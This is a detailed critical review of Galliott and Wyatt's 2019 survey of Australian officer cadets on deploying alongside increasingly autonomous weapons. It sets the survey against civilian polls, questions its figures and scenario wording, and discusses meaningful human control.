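# Galliott and Wyatt's survey of Australian officer cadets on autonomous weapons

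## Why trainee officers were asked, and how the survey was done

In early 2019 a research group at the University of New South Wales in Canberra surveyed more than 800 trainee officers of the Australian Defence Force about going into combat alongside armed robots. Most were willing to serve beside a robot that people control, but nearly half were unwilling to serve beside one that sets its own tasks and acts without human input. The main account of the results is Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020). Jai Galliott, a former naval officer, directed the group, and Austin Wyatt was a research associate there.

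An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations talks in Geneva call these "lethal autonomous weapon systems" (LAWS), and campaigners for a ban call them killer robots. Governments have not agreed on a definition. In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) collected seven definitions from scholars and official bodies. They adopted one from a Dutch advisory council that covers only weapons whose attack nobody can stop after launch. Another includes reusable unmanned military systems with any level of autonomy. Two survey respondents who read the same label may therefore picture quite different machines. Galliott and Wyatt described four robots of increasing independence and asked about each.

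The Australian Defence Force Academy, in Canberra, gives future officers of all three services a university education alongside their military training. Army and Air Force trainees are officer cadets and Navy trainees are midshipmen, but "cadets" here means both. Their first command might be an infantry platoon, an air defence unit or an artillery battery, and it may include a human-machine team, in which people and robots carry out a mission together (Galliott and Wyatt write "manned-unmanned team"). In *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, a book chapter on the same survey, Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka expect this generation to be the first to deploy autonomous systems systematically. Galliott and Wyatt add a practical reason for asking cadets. If the lieutenant leading a rifle platoon does not want to work with a robot, the soldiers are unlikely to trust it either,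 and the platoon will probably leave it behind regardless of doctrine. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

### Civilian polls, 2013 to 2019

Most of the opinion research available in 2019 concerned civilians, many of them American. In May 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,000 Americans how they felt about the trend towards completely autonomous weapons in war. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter 2013) reported that 39% strongly opposed the trend, 16% somewhat opposed it, 26% favoured it and 18% were not sure. In answer to a second question, 53% backed the campaign for a treaty ban.

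Galliott and Wyatt fault this poll for "leading and highly emotive terminology". Carpenter had checked for that by having half her sample read about "robotic weapons" and half about "lethal robots". In openDemocracy's *How scared are people of “killer robots” and why does it matter*, she reported that the difference between the two groups' responses was within the margin of error. The Australian questionnaire's own phrase, "potentially lethal robots", is hardly less emotive.

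The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank at the University of British Columbia, ran the next poll, an international online questionnaire in 14 languages that anyone could answer. Two results from its report, *The Ethics and Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), based on 1,002 respondents, often reappear in later work: 67% wanted all such weapons banned and 85% opposed their offensive use. Both figures need careful reading because the 67% comes from a question about which types people would most want banned if certain types were banned, and the 85% includes people who would accept the weapons for defence. When asked simply whether anyone should develop or use them, 56% answered no. The most common reason for rejecting the weapons, which 34% chose, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions.

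Michael Horowitz, then at the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether such opposition depends on context. In a 2016 experiment with a convenience sample (people who are easy to reach, rather than a cross-section of the public), he first asked a question close to Carpenter's and found 48% opposed and 38% in favour. In other versions, he stipulated that the weapons would protect US troops and work better than the alternatives. Galliott and Wyatt report that opposition then fell to 27%. Carpenter, discussing the same experiment, wrote that 50% remained opposed after the prompts. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they describe different versions of the question.

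The largest poll took place in December 2018, weeks before the cadets' survey. The research company Ipsos questioned 18,795 people in 26 countries on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated. Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition to Killer Robots* (2019) reports that 61% of respondents opposed the weapons and 22% supported them. Opposition varied a good deal by country. According to Ipsos (2019), 60% of Chinese respondents and 52% of Americans were opposed, but only 37% of Indians were. Among the 1,000 Australians, 59% were opposed, 16% were in favour and 25% were unsure.

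Ipsos asked only opponents for their reasons. Amnesty International reported that 66% of them thought machines should not be allowed to kill and 54% worried that the weapons would be unaccountable. An earlier poll, in January 2017, found 56% opposition in 23 countries, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) gives 62% in 28 countries for December 2020. Each poll covered more countries than the last, so the added countries may explain as much of the rise as any change of opinion.

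### The Martens Clause

Campaigners commission such polls partly for a legal reason. The Martens Clause dates from the Hague Conventions on the laws of war and reappears in Additional Protocol II to the Geneva Conventions. Under the clause, humane principles and "the dictates of the public conscience" protect people even in cases that existing law does not cover. Human Rights Watch used the clause in 2012 to argue that many people find the idea of a machine deciding to kill shocking and unacceptable, and that states should take that reaction into account when they work out what the public conscience requires. Carpenter ran her 2013 poll to find out whether the revulsion was as widespread as Human Rights Watch supposed.

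Legal scholars disagree about how to apply the clause, and Carpenter and Horowitz disagreed about what would count as evidence. Horowitz concluded from his experiment that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience, because opposition to them depended on context. Carpenter replied, in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), that Horowitz had prompted people only with the weapons' advantages and never with malfunctions or dead civilians. She argued that this measured how readily people set aside a moral position for practical gain. Similarly, she noted, some respondents accept torture when given a ticking-bomb story, but this does not show that the public has no moral objection to it. Her complaint about one-sided prompts is fair, but unprompted answers are not necessarily a better guide to conscience, since many people know these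 weapons mainly from films.

Some of Carpenter's respondents opposed a ban on autonomous weapons because they thought the decision belonged to the military; one wrote, "Let those who want the ban be the ones who fight in person." That objection would be much weaker if soldiers themselves disliked the weapons.

### What was known about soldiers

Galliott and Wyatt wrote that the literature generally assumes military personnel are keener on autonomous weapons than civilians are, and that the purpose of their survey was to test this assumption. They cite no work that makes the assumption, but it does seem to be common. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024) opens with the similar observation that researchers often expect junior personnel to trust AI.

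Earlier evidence was mixed. In *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, Moshkina and Arkin analysed 430 responses to an online survey that closed in October 2007. They asked whether it was acceptable to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control or an autonomous robot in six roles, from reconnaissance to direct combat. Among the 127 respondents with military experience, average acceptance was 87% for the soldier, 79% for the controlled robot and 55% for the autonomous robot. Among the general public, acceptance of the autonomous robot was 43%. But the respondents were volunteers, and by the report's figures about half of those with military experience had also done robotics research, which may explain some of the gap between the two groups.

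Carpenter found the reverse in Duck of Minerva's *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013). She reported that military personnel, veterans and their families opposed the weapons more strongly than the general public, and that active-duty troops opposed them most. But a national sample of 1,000 contains very few active-duty troops, so this evidence is thin too.

The Australian survey was poorly suited to settling the matter because it had no civilian comparison group and asked about willingness to serve with a robot, whereas the polls had asked about support or opposition. A cadet who thinks a weapon should not exist may still be willing to deploy with it.

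Galliott and Wyatt also wrote that there had been "no concentrated, published efforts" to learn how military end users would perceive such systems. This overlooks Verdiesen's (2017) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Agency perception and moral values related to Autonomous Weapons*, which surveyed people working at the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Verdiesen sent an anonymous survey link to about 40 military personnel, who passed it on. Of the 239 people who gave usable answers, 149 were military and 90 were civilian staff. The journal article, written with Santoni de Sio and Dignum, followed in December 2019.

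Each respondent read one of three versions of a story in which an armed drone protects a supply convoy near Mosul, Iraq. The drone attacks an approaching car, killing four passengers, one of them a known insurgent, and five children playing near the road. In one version a person operated the drone, in another it was autonomous, and in the third it was autonomous and weighed up its options before attacking. On a scale from 0 to 100, average trust was 41 for the human-operated drone and 30 for each autonomous one. Worry about the drone's actions averaged 53 for the human-operated version and 67 and 72 for the autonomous ones. Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and unrepresentative. The experiment still comes closer than the Australian survey to isolating the effect of autonomy, because the events were the same in every version.

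Galliott and Wyatt's claim to have run the largest survey of serving military personnel on autonomous weapons is better supported, because they had more than five times as many military respondents as Verdiesen.

### The sample, the sponsors and the hypotheses

The main article gives the total only as "more than 800", but its other figures imply a total between about 810 and 820, since 27 respondents make up 3.3% of the sample, 32 make up 3.9% and the 365 Army cadets make up 45%. Air Force cadets accounted for 33% and Navy midshipmen for 22%. Nearly all the respondents (97.6%) were aged 18 to 24, and the years of study were about evenly represented. Women made up 26.8%. *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2021) gives the share of women among the force's junior officers, the nearest comparable group, as 21.5%.

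The main article does not explain how the group recruited the cadets, how many declined, or whether everyone saw the four robots in the same order. Without a response rate, readers cannot judge whether cadets interested in robots were more likely to answer. The order could also affect the answers, because a respondent who sees the robots from least to most independent can tell what the researchers are comparing. Moshkina and Arkin reported how many invitations they sent, and they reversed the order of the questions for some respondents.

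The main article does not print the full questionnaire, but it describes questions on ten possible benefits and 13 possible risks. Other parts appear in two more articles and a book chapter. Galliott and Wyatt's article in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* lists ten items about a robot's design. Their 2021 article in *Defence Studies* quotes a question that asked cadets to rank who should be held responsible when an autonomous system makes an error. The book chapter covers military work and its incentives, including whether cadets would rather oversee a robot or carry out a mission themselves.

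Galliott and Wyatt acknowledge support from the Australian Department of Defence, the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Spitfire Foundation and the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre. A human research ethics committee of the Departments of Defence and Veterans' Affairs approved the study. The cadets' employer therefore helped fund and approve the research. If that influenced the cadets' answers, it probably made them sound more willing, which would make their stated reluctance more credible. Galliott's history does not suggest a simple bias either way. A trade-press report, *Australian military to state clear position on killer robot ethics next year*, describes him as a former supporter of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots who was running a five-year, $9 million study of the ethical constraints such weapons require.

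Galliott and Wyatt set out three hypotheses:

- A majority of cadets would oppose machines "allowed to kill" without direct human control, as civilians had in the polls.
- Their views would swing sharply towards opposition depending on how each scenario described the level of meaningful human control. The phrase has no agreed definition; roughly, it means that people keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to be answerable for its use of force.
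- They would care most about protecting their own forces, cutting procurement costs and sparing people dull, dirty or dangerous work, because published doctrine in Australia and its close allies stresses these things.

Galliott and Wyatt based their hypothesis about human control on Horowitz's results, but they changed the weapon from one scenario to the next, while Horowitz kept the weapon the same and changed the circumstances of its use. In their scenario one, a human operates every function, while in scenario four a robot creates and completes its own tasks in any environment. A drop in willingness from one scenario to the next is therefore evidence of how cadets react to a more independent machine. Unlike Horowitz's experiment, the survey cannot show that people change their minds about the same machine when the context changes.

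## How willingness to serve with robots fell as autonomy rose

Galliott and Wyatt asked the cadets how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission". The answers ran from willing, through somewhat willing, uncertain and somewhat unwilling, to unwilling. Cadets answered for each of four "potentially lethal robots", which a footnote describes:

- In scenario one, the robot needs a human operator to control every function.
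- In scenario two, human operators control the robot, but it can perform some preprogrammed functions independently.
- In scenario three, the robot can use preprogrammed "decision making" to determine how to employ force in predefined areas, without the need for direct human oversight.
- In scenario four, the robot can imitate human-level decision making. It creates and completes its own tasks in any environment without human input, and it learns from its mistakes.

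The PDF of Galliott and Wyatt's article omits this footnote, so its readers cannot tell what the robot in scenario four could do. *A consideration of how emerging military leaders perceive themes* repeats the four descriptions, lettered A to D.

The table shows the answers. Figures marked "about" and the limits for scenario four are calculated from numbers in the article's text.

| Scenario | Willing or somewhat willing | Unsure | Somewhat unwilling or unwilling |
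|---|---|---|---|
| One: a human controls every function | about 94% | about 3% | 3.3% |
| Two: a human controls the robot, which has some preprogrammed functions | about 87% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Three: the robot decides how to use force in set areas | 51.7% | 16.6% | about 32% |
| Four: the robot sets its own tasks anywhere | at least 13% | at most 39% | about 47% |

Very few cadets objected to deploying with a robot under full human control. Seven were unwilling, 20 were somewhat unwilling and 24 were unsure. When the robot could perform some functions by itself, those numbers rose to 17, 32 and 55.

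Support fell most between scenarios two and three, by about 35 percentage points. In scenario three, 15.8% of cadets were willing to serve with the robot and about 36% were only somewhat willing. Galliott and Wyatt write that uncertainty "rose 16.6 percent from 6.8 percent", which could mean a rise to 16.6% or a rise of 16.6 points, to 23.4%. The correct figure is almost certainly 16.6%. Among Army cadets 16.4% were unsure, and the share was lower among Air Force cadets, so a total of 23.4% would require nearly half the midshipmen to have been unsure.

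Between scenarios three and four, the share of cadets who were willing without qualification fell only slightly, from 15.8% to 13.2%. Most of the change came from cadets who were somewhat willing or unsure, whose share fell from 52.5% to about 39%. The share who were unwilling or somewhat unwilling grew from about 32% to about 47%.

### Whether a majority refused

Galliott and Wyatt call scenario four "the only scenario in which a majority of respondents would not deploy". In their conclusion they go further and write that "a significant majority would be unwilling" to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. Their own figures do not support either statement if "unwilling" has its ordinary meaning. In scenario four, 48.2% of Army cadets, 50% of Air Force cadets and 41.9% of Navy midshipmen were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. No service exceeded half, so the whole group cannot have done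 so either. Weighting each figure by the service's share of the sample gives the total:

0.45 × 48.2% + 0.33 × 50% + 0.22 × 41.9% ≈ 47.4%

That is roughly 385 cadets out of about 815.

Counting the unsure as well produces a majority, and Galliott and Wyatt probably did this. In a footnote about scenario three, they write that 189 of the 365 Army cadets, almost 52%, "expressed discomfort" about deploying with the robot. That total includes the 14% who were unwilling, the 21.4% who were somewhat unwilling and the 16.4% (about 60 cadets) who were unsure.

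Counting unsure cadets with the unwilling would also explain why Galliott and Wyatt thought scenario four was the only one with a majority against. In scenario three, 48.3% of all cadets were unwilling, somewhat unwilling or unsure. In scenario four, that total would pass half if only 2.6% of the sample were unsure. If as many cadets were unsure as in scenario three, the total was about 64%.

Nearly half the cadets were reluctant to serve with the most independent robot, and most did not say they were willing. A cadet who is unsure may only want to know whether the robot works, and a successful trial might settle the matter, but one who has already decided against the robot may be harder to persuade.

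The press repeated the stronger version. The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* reported that most trainees were "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling" to serve with the most autonomous machine. Government Executive's *Soldiers Don’t Trust Robot Battle Buddies. Can Virtual Training Fix That?* (2020) quoted the "significant majority" line and added that frontline personnel were more apprehensive than their commanders. The survey provides no evidence for that comparison because all its respondents were trainees.

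Galliott and colleagues summarise the same survey differently in their book chapter, arguing that cadets are open to working with autonomous systems "under the right conditions". This fits the figures better, since large majorities accepted the robots that people control and a slim majority accepted the robot that decides how to use force within set areas.

### Where autonomous weapons begin

The conclusion about "fully autonomous" weapons also depends on how that term is defined. Galliott and Wyatt treat scenario three as roughly a semi-autonomous weapon and scenario four as one that meets common definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The US Department of Defense distinguishes the two differently. Under its definitions, as quoted by The Cipher Brief, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected, while an autonomous weapon can select its own.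 The Congressional Research Service notes that these definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in choosing and engaging targets, rather than on the technology's sophistication.

By that test, the robot in scenario three may already be an autonomous weapon. It decides how to use force and needs no direct oversight, although the description doesn't specify who picks the targets. If the robot does, then 51.7% of the cadets were at least somewhat willing to serve with an autonomous weapon, which is nearly the opposite of the article's conclusion.

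Scenario four, however, goes well beyond what the American definition requires. A weapon can select and attack targets even if it lacks human-level judgement, cannot invent its own missions and works only in some environments. Galliott and Wyatt were free to choose a narrower definition, but the cadets' reaction to such an extreme machine is weak evidence of how they would react to a simpler autonomous weapon, such as one that searches a small area for enemy tanks.

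The scenarios also leave out an important case, so cadets could not say how they felt about a robot that can attack by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* distinguishes such weapons, which have a human "on the loop", from those with a human "in the loop". The two types correspond roughly to the Pentagon's operator-supervised and semi-autonomous categories, respectively. Galliott and Wyatt observe that the case for human-machine teams assumes that keeping people in or on the loop eases the ethical and legal problems. Yet their scenarios go straight from a robot that people control to one that needs no direct oversight.

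### Differences between the services

Army cadets were the most reluctant to serve with the robot in scenario three, where 14% were unwilling, compared with 9.3% of Air Force cadets and 7.8% of midshipmen. Including those who were somewhat unwilling raises the Army figure to about 35%, compared with about 29% for the other two services combined. Midshipmen were notably more willing than the others in scenario two but more uncertain in scenarios three and four. Their lower opposition in scenario four, 41.9%, may reflect indecision more than enthusiasm.

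Galliott and Wyatt write that opposition was highest in the Army in all four scenarios, but their figures for scenario four show that 50% of Air Force cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, compared with 48.2% of Army cadets. They may have counted only those who chose "unwilling", as they did when comparing the services in scenario three, but they do not give that figure for scenario four in the text.

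These gaps are small, and the article includes no statistical test of them. A rough calculation suggests that even if the services did not differ, the widest gap in scenario four, eight points between the Air Force and the Navy, would arise by chance about one time in ten. The Army's higher rate of outright unwillingness in scenario three is stronger evidence of a difference, because a gap that large between the Army and the other services would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. Still, an occasional result like this is to be expected when comparing three services across four scenarios.

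Galliott and Wyatt argue that the culture of each service cannot fully explain the differences, because the cadets had done most of their training together. This is reasonable, but cadets who choose the Army may differ from those who choose the Navy. Cadets from different services may also have pictured different machines. An Army cadet might imagine an armed vehicle moving among a platoon, and a midshipman might imagine a gun bolted to a ship. Galliott and Wyatt suggest a follow-up study that would ask each service about the systems it plans to acquire, which would help show how much of the difference comes from the machines people have in mind.

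### What changed from one robot to the next

The cadets' answers swung sharply towards opposition as human control decreased across the four scenarios, which Galliott and Wyatt had expected. But other things changed along with control, so its loss may not fully explain the fall in willingness.

Scenario three is the first to mention force. All four robots are "potentially lethal", but the preprogrammed functions in scenario two could be steering or landing. In scenario three, the robot decides how to employ force, and people no longer need to oversee it directly. Willingness to serve fell most between scenarios two and three. Cadets may have been uncomfortable with a machine using force, with the lack of direct oversight, or with the combination. The survey could have helped separate these explanations by including a robot that drove itself through a predefined area without oversight but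 fired only on command.

Even more changes between scenarios three and four:

- The robot's decisions are no longer preprogrammed but imitate human-level decision making.
- It can work in any environment, where before it could use force only in predefined areas.
- It creates its own tasks.
- It needs no human input of any kind.
- It learns from its mistakes.

Any of these could put a cadet off. An officer might accept a robot that chooses its own targets on an empty stretch of sea but reject the same robot in a crowded city. Another might worry mainly about learning, because a machine that changes its behaviour during a deployment may no longer act as it did in training. The phrase "learning from its mistakes" also implies that this robot makes mistakes, which the other descriptions do not mention. In combat, a mistake could kill civilians or members of the cadet's own platoon. Galliott and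 Wyatt say they adopted neutral language, but this wording probably made some cadets more likely to refuse. The promise of human-level decisions may have made others more willing.

The descriptions also omit each robot's reliability, its mission and whether it has been tested, so cadets had to fill in these details themselves. If they assumed that a more independent robot would be less reliable, their lower willingness partly reflects that assumption. Separating these influences requires an experiment that varies one feature at a time. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, for example, reports a later experiment in which US service members' willingness depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations.

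### What "unwilling" means

The question also does not test Galliott and Wyatt's hypothesis that most cadets would oppose machines that kill without human control, because cadets could answer "unwilling" for different reasons. One might think it wrong for a machine to kill anyone. Another might have no moral objection but not want to be near the machine when it malfunctions. A third might worry about being blamed for what it does. Answering "unwilling" also does not mean that a cadet supports a ban.

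For this reason, the gap between the cadets' 47% and the 61% opposition that Human Rights Watch reported from the Ipsos poll does not mean that cadets favour autonomous weapons more than civilians do.

The answers also don't predict what the cadets would do. Officers generally deploy when their superiors order them to, with the equipment their unit has. Cadets who answered "unwilling" were stating a preference, but Galliott and Wyatt's phrase "would not deploy" presents it as a forecast. A reluctant officer is more likely to leave the robot unused, as Galliott and Wyatt suggest elsewhere in the article, than to refuse the mission.

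### Objections to functions already in service

A few cadets objected to scenarios one and two, but Galliott and Wyatt point out that these descriptions could apply to equipment the Australian Defence Force already uses. Their examples are the remotely operated turret on the Bushmaster armoured vehicle, the Phalanx gun system, which identifies targets automatically, and the Reaper drone, which can navigate by itself while a person controls its weapons. They doubt that cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with such equipment. They think the objections show the power of words like "robot" and "lethal", and they recommend fact-based training to dispel "remaining myths".

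*Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, by a committee of the Parliament of Australia, defines uncrewed systems as vehicles that can be piloted remotely but are fully controlled by humans, and notes that people normally call them drones. The robot in scenario one could easily be such a drone, but a cadet who is used to drones may still balk at a "potentially lethal robot".

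But Galliott and Wyatt did not ask the cadets about the Bushmaster, the Phalanx or the Reaper, so they are guessing at half of the comparison. The Phalanx is also an awkward example because in its automatic mode it can fire on an incoming missile without a further command, which makes it more like the robot in scenario three than the one in scenario two.

Only 27 cadets objected in scenario one and 49 in scenario two. In a survey of this size, a few people will misread a question or tick the wrong box, and the seven firm refusals in scenario one could include several such errors. Some objections may also be sensible. A robot that needs an operator for every function takes up one soldier's attention in a firefight and may become useless if the enemy jams its radio link, so it would be a mistake to treat this concern as a myth in training.

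Researchers could test the idea about wording by describing the same remotely operated turret to all the cadets, but calling it a "lethal robot" for a randomly chosen half and a "remote weapon station" for the rest. If the first group were less willing to deploy with it, the wording would be the cause.

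## The benefits, risks and design features the cadets rated as important

Galliott and Wyatt also asked the cadets to rate the importance of 10 possible benefits and 13 possible risks of autonomous systems. Cadets could rate each one as important, somewhat important, somewhat unimportant or unimportant, or say they were unsure. The ratings show how much cadets say a factor matters, which may differ from how much it affects their choices.

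Most cadets rated almost everything at least somewhat important, so the share who chose the top answer is more informative. The table shows the figures that Galliott and Wyatt quote in their text.

| Benefit or risk | Important | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: less harm to Australian forces, allies or civilians (three items) | 83–89% | |
| Benefit: new jobs and skills | 33.6% | 11.7% somewhat unimportant |
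| Benefit: lower costs | 26.5% | 15.5% somewhat unimportant |
| Benefit: less harm to enemy combatants | under 12% | |
| Risk: inaccurate targeting and identification | over 86% | |
| Risk: safety | 83% | |
| Risk: loss of human control | 75.5% | 13% somewhat important |
| Risk: accountability | 59.4% | 29.1% somewhat important |
| Risk: weaker command authority | 53.8% | just over 9% unsure |
| Risk: effect on unit cohesion | 45.4% | just over 9% unsure |

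On average, about 40% of cadets rated each of the other four benefits important. Among the risks, cadets gave less weight to the cost of building and maintaining the systems, job losses, psychological harm and conflict with the values of their service.

Galliott and Wyatt expected cadets to give priority to protecting their own forces, cutting costs, and sparing people dull, dirty or dangerous work. They were right that protecting their own forces would matter most to cadets, but wrong about costs. They give no rating for sparing people such work, but it must have ranked below the three protective benefits, which they describe as clearly the most influential. Their hypothesis didn't mention civilians, whose safety the cadets rated about as highly as that of their own side.

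Galliott and Wyatt see the low rating for cost as a clear difference between the cadets and the leadership of the Australian Defence Force, but they didn't survey senior officers. The leadership does care about cost. In a planning document that The Canberra Times obtained, it promises more combat capability "within planned resources". But the cadets were asked about deploying with a robot, and its price has little bearing on that. A general asked the same question might also rate cost low, and still care about it when deciding what to buy.

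### Human control and accountability

The share of cadets who rated loss of human control as important was 16 percentage points higher than the share for accountability. Galliott and Wyatt suggest that cadets worried more about robots going "rogue" than about military accountability, which officers must consider anyway. When "somewhat important" ratings are included, the share is 88.5% for both risks. Very few cadets dismissed either risk, but they felt more strongly about loss of control.

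Another, simpler explanation is that cadets may reasonably have considered control more urgent than accountability. If an officer loses control of an armed robot, people may die within seconds, while the inquiry into who was to blame comes later. Some cadets may also have assumed that the commander would take the blame whatever happened, so accountability would not have seemed in doubt.

### Differences between the services

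Navy midshipmen were the most likely to rate benefits important. Air Force cadets chose "important" least often and "somewhat important" most often. Army cadets gave less weight to every benefit except the three protective ones, and they were about twice as likely as the others to call lower costs unimportant. They were also more likely to rate safety and accuracy important. Galliott and Wyatt attribute this to Army cadets expecting to fight on land, often among civilians, with their own soldiers close to the machine. This fits Army cadets' greater reluctance to deploy with scenario three's robot, which decides how to use force within set areas.

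Some of the other differences involve very few people. Galliott and Wyatt report that 7.5% of Air Force cadets called accountability somewhat unimportant, compared with 5.2% of Army cadets and 2.8% of midshipmen. In a sample of about 815, those percentages represent roughly 20 Air Force cadets, 19 Army cadets and five midshipmen.

### Harm to the enemy

Few cadets valued reducing harm to enemy combatants. Galliott and Wyatt call this "a warning sign", especially for counterinsurgency and urban operations, and recommend more ethics training.

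The cadets' answer about enemy suffering is less alarming given how the question was worded. Galliott and Wyatt asked how much each benefit influenced cadets' views on deploying with autonomous systems, not whether enemy suffering matters. The item also covered enemy combatants in general. The law of armed conflict allows soldiers to attack enemy fighters but forbids killing those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A cadet who would never harm a prisoner might still see no reason to prefer a weapon that injures fewer armed opponents.

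Cadets may also have doubted that the benefit was real. It is easier to imagine with a weapon that attacks equipment. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) notes that Israel's Harpy, which can operate without human supervision in one of its settings, targets only military radar. A cadet who pictured an armed robot advancing with a platoon had less reason to expect it to spare the enemy.

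The figure of under 12% does not support Galliott and Wyatt's claim that cadets "widely dismissed" this benefit, because it leaves out everyone who chose "somewhat important". Air Force cadets gave that answer more often than the others. Army cadets were twice as likely as Air Force cadets to call the benefit unimportant.

Still, indifference to the enemy is a reasonable worry. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on autonomous weapons and systematic killing, discusses the fear of the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the philosopher Günther Anders that replacing human labour with technology would make killing more dispassionate and lead to more violence. If a robot cannot recognise a surrender, the enemy soldier's life may depend on whether the officer in charge is watching for one. A question about surrendering or wounded fighters would have shown much more clearly whether cadets would watch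 for them.

### Psychological harm and service values

Galliott and Wyatt also found "a concerning lack of emphasis" on the emotional and psychological effects that deploying a robotic weapon could have on the cadets' own side. Among the cadets, 11.8% rated psychological harm "unimportant or somewhat important", and 18.4% gave those ratings to conflict with service values. About 13% were unsure how to rate these risks.

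The wording is almost certainly a slip for "unimportant or somewhat unimportant". Galliott and Wyatt use the same phrase for safety and accuracy, and say it applies to less than 2% of cadets. But only 83% rated safety important and hardly anyone was unsure, so about 15% must have chosen "somewhat important".

With that correction, the results look less worrying. If 11.8% of cadets gave psychological harm little weight and about 13% were unsure, then about 75% rated it at least somewhat important. The figure for service values is about 69%. These risks still ranked below safety and accuracy.

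A low rating is also ambiguous, because a risk can seem unimportant either because it would do little damage or because it is unlikely to happen. Even a cadet who cared deeply about Army values might call a conflict with them unimportant after concluding that robots would fit comfortably with those values.

Galliott and Wyatt cite research on psychological injury among American drone operators, but it is not clear how well this applies to autonomous weapons. Drone crews may watch a person for hours before they fire. An autonomous weapon might spare its operator that experience, or it might leave an officer feeling guilty about deaths that nobody on the team chose, so "unsure" was a sensible answer for a cadet in 2019. But *Conscientious Centaurs*, an article on human-machine teams, points out that current plans mostly have people working in partnership with these weapons. Officers in such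 teams would remain close to the killing, so cadets who expected robots to spare them psychological harm may have been too optimistic.

In their book chapter on the survey, Galliott and colleagues raise a related danger, "moral deskilling", in which people who leave decisions to machines may lose their ability to make moral judgements. An officer could lose this ability without feeling any distress, so a question about psychological harm would not reveal the loss.

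### What cadets wanted from a robot's design

The ratings of risk suggest that cadets wanted robots to be safe, accurate and under control, but not how an engineer should build one. Galliott and Wyatt took up that question in a 2021 article in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, using two lists of five factors. The first list concerns the experience of using a system:

- how well the user understands how it works
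- how easy it is to use
- how the user feels about it while it is in use
- how well it serves the user's purpose
- how well it fits the operational context

The second list covers ways to find out who authorised a robot's actions, receive a description of what it plans to do, determine how much risk it will assume in targeting, confirm that it has understood a command, and determine how confident it is in the decisions behind its actions.

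According to the abstract, ease of use and users' feelings about the idea of an autonomous weapon would be less of a barrier to trusted deployment than whether the system makes decisions in a robust, transparent and reliable way and whether its operators or supervisors can monitor it meaningfully. The abstract gives no percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

Interview research at the University of Alabama in Huntsville reached a similar conclusion about transparency (UAH, *Transparency about autonomous military systems is critical to acceptance, research says*). *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by US Army researchers Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), found more concern about ease of use than the cadets showed. It was among the leading concerns of the soldiers surveyed, some of whom answered after taking part in mock battles, along with reliability,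 weight, power and ruggedness. The cadets may have considered ease of use less important because few of them had yet struggled with equipment in the field. Ease of use and transparency overlap, because soldiers cannot monitor a robot if they are too tired to read its display under fire.

### How the second list would serve meaningful human control

Galliott and Wyatt present these design choices as ways to help junior officers exercise meaningful human control. Roff and Moyes (2021), in *Meaningful Human Control*, explain that people left the details of this idea open to encourage agreement. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose account Heijnen (2024) discusses, try to fill in these details with two conditions. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands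 the system and their own responsibility for it. The five items on the second list serve these conditions in different ways.

Knowing who authorised an action helps most with tracing responsibility. If a robot passes from one platoon to another during a battle and then hits the wrong building, investigators can use a record of who gave the order to decide whom to question. An officer who knows that the record exists may also take more care. But the record cannot show that the officer understood what the robot would do.

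A description of the robot's planned actions lets an officer compare them with the purpose of the mission. If the planned route crosses a schoolyard, the officer may know a reason to choose another. The description only helps if it arrives early enough for someone to act on it.

The item about risk could refer to the risk of hitting the wrong person or to danger to the robot itself. If it means the risk of hitting the wrong person, it would let a commander judge whether the robot's threshold for attacking is acceptable in a particular place, such as a crowded market. If it means danger to the robot, it matters because a commander can have a machine hold its fire for longer than a soldier could safely wait. "Determine" could also mean either finding out the level of risk or setting it.

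Confirming that the robot has understood a command is like having a soldier repeat an order over the radio. It would catch a mistyped map reference before the robot acted on it. For a more complex order, the robot would have to restate its planned actions, because merely acknowledging receipt would not reveal a misunderstanding.

The robot's confidence can help an officer decide when to look more closely. A robot that reports 60% confidence that a vehicle is hostile should probably wait for a person to check. The number is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that the robot is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. In a small questionnaire that Mezzacappa and colleagues gave to 22 soldiers, the average confidence they required before taking action was between 70% and 80%, but even a perfectly calibrated robot is wrong one time in five when it reports 80% confidence.

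These numbers could also weaken the sense of responsibility they are meant to support. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute in Hawaii, warns that confidence scores and formal checks can act as "a kind of moral car wash". Leaders may come to see an attack as technically authorised rather than as their own decision. For example, an officer who approves every strike with a score above 90% may have stopped using any judgement, despite having the information.

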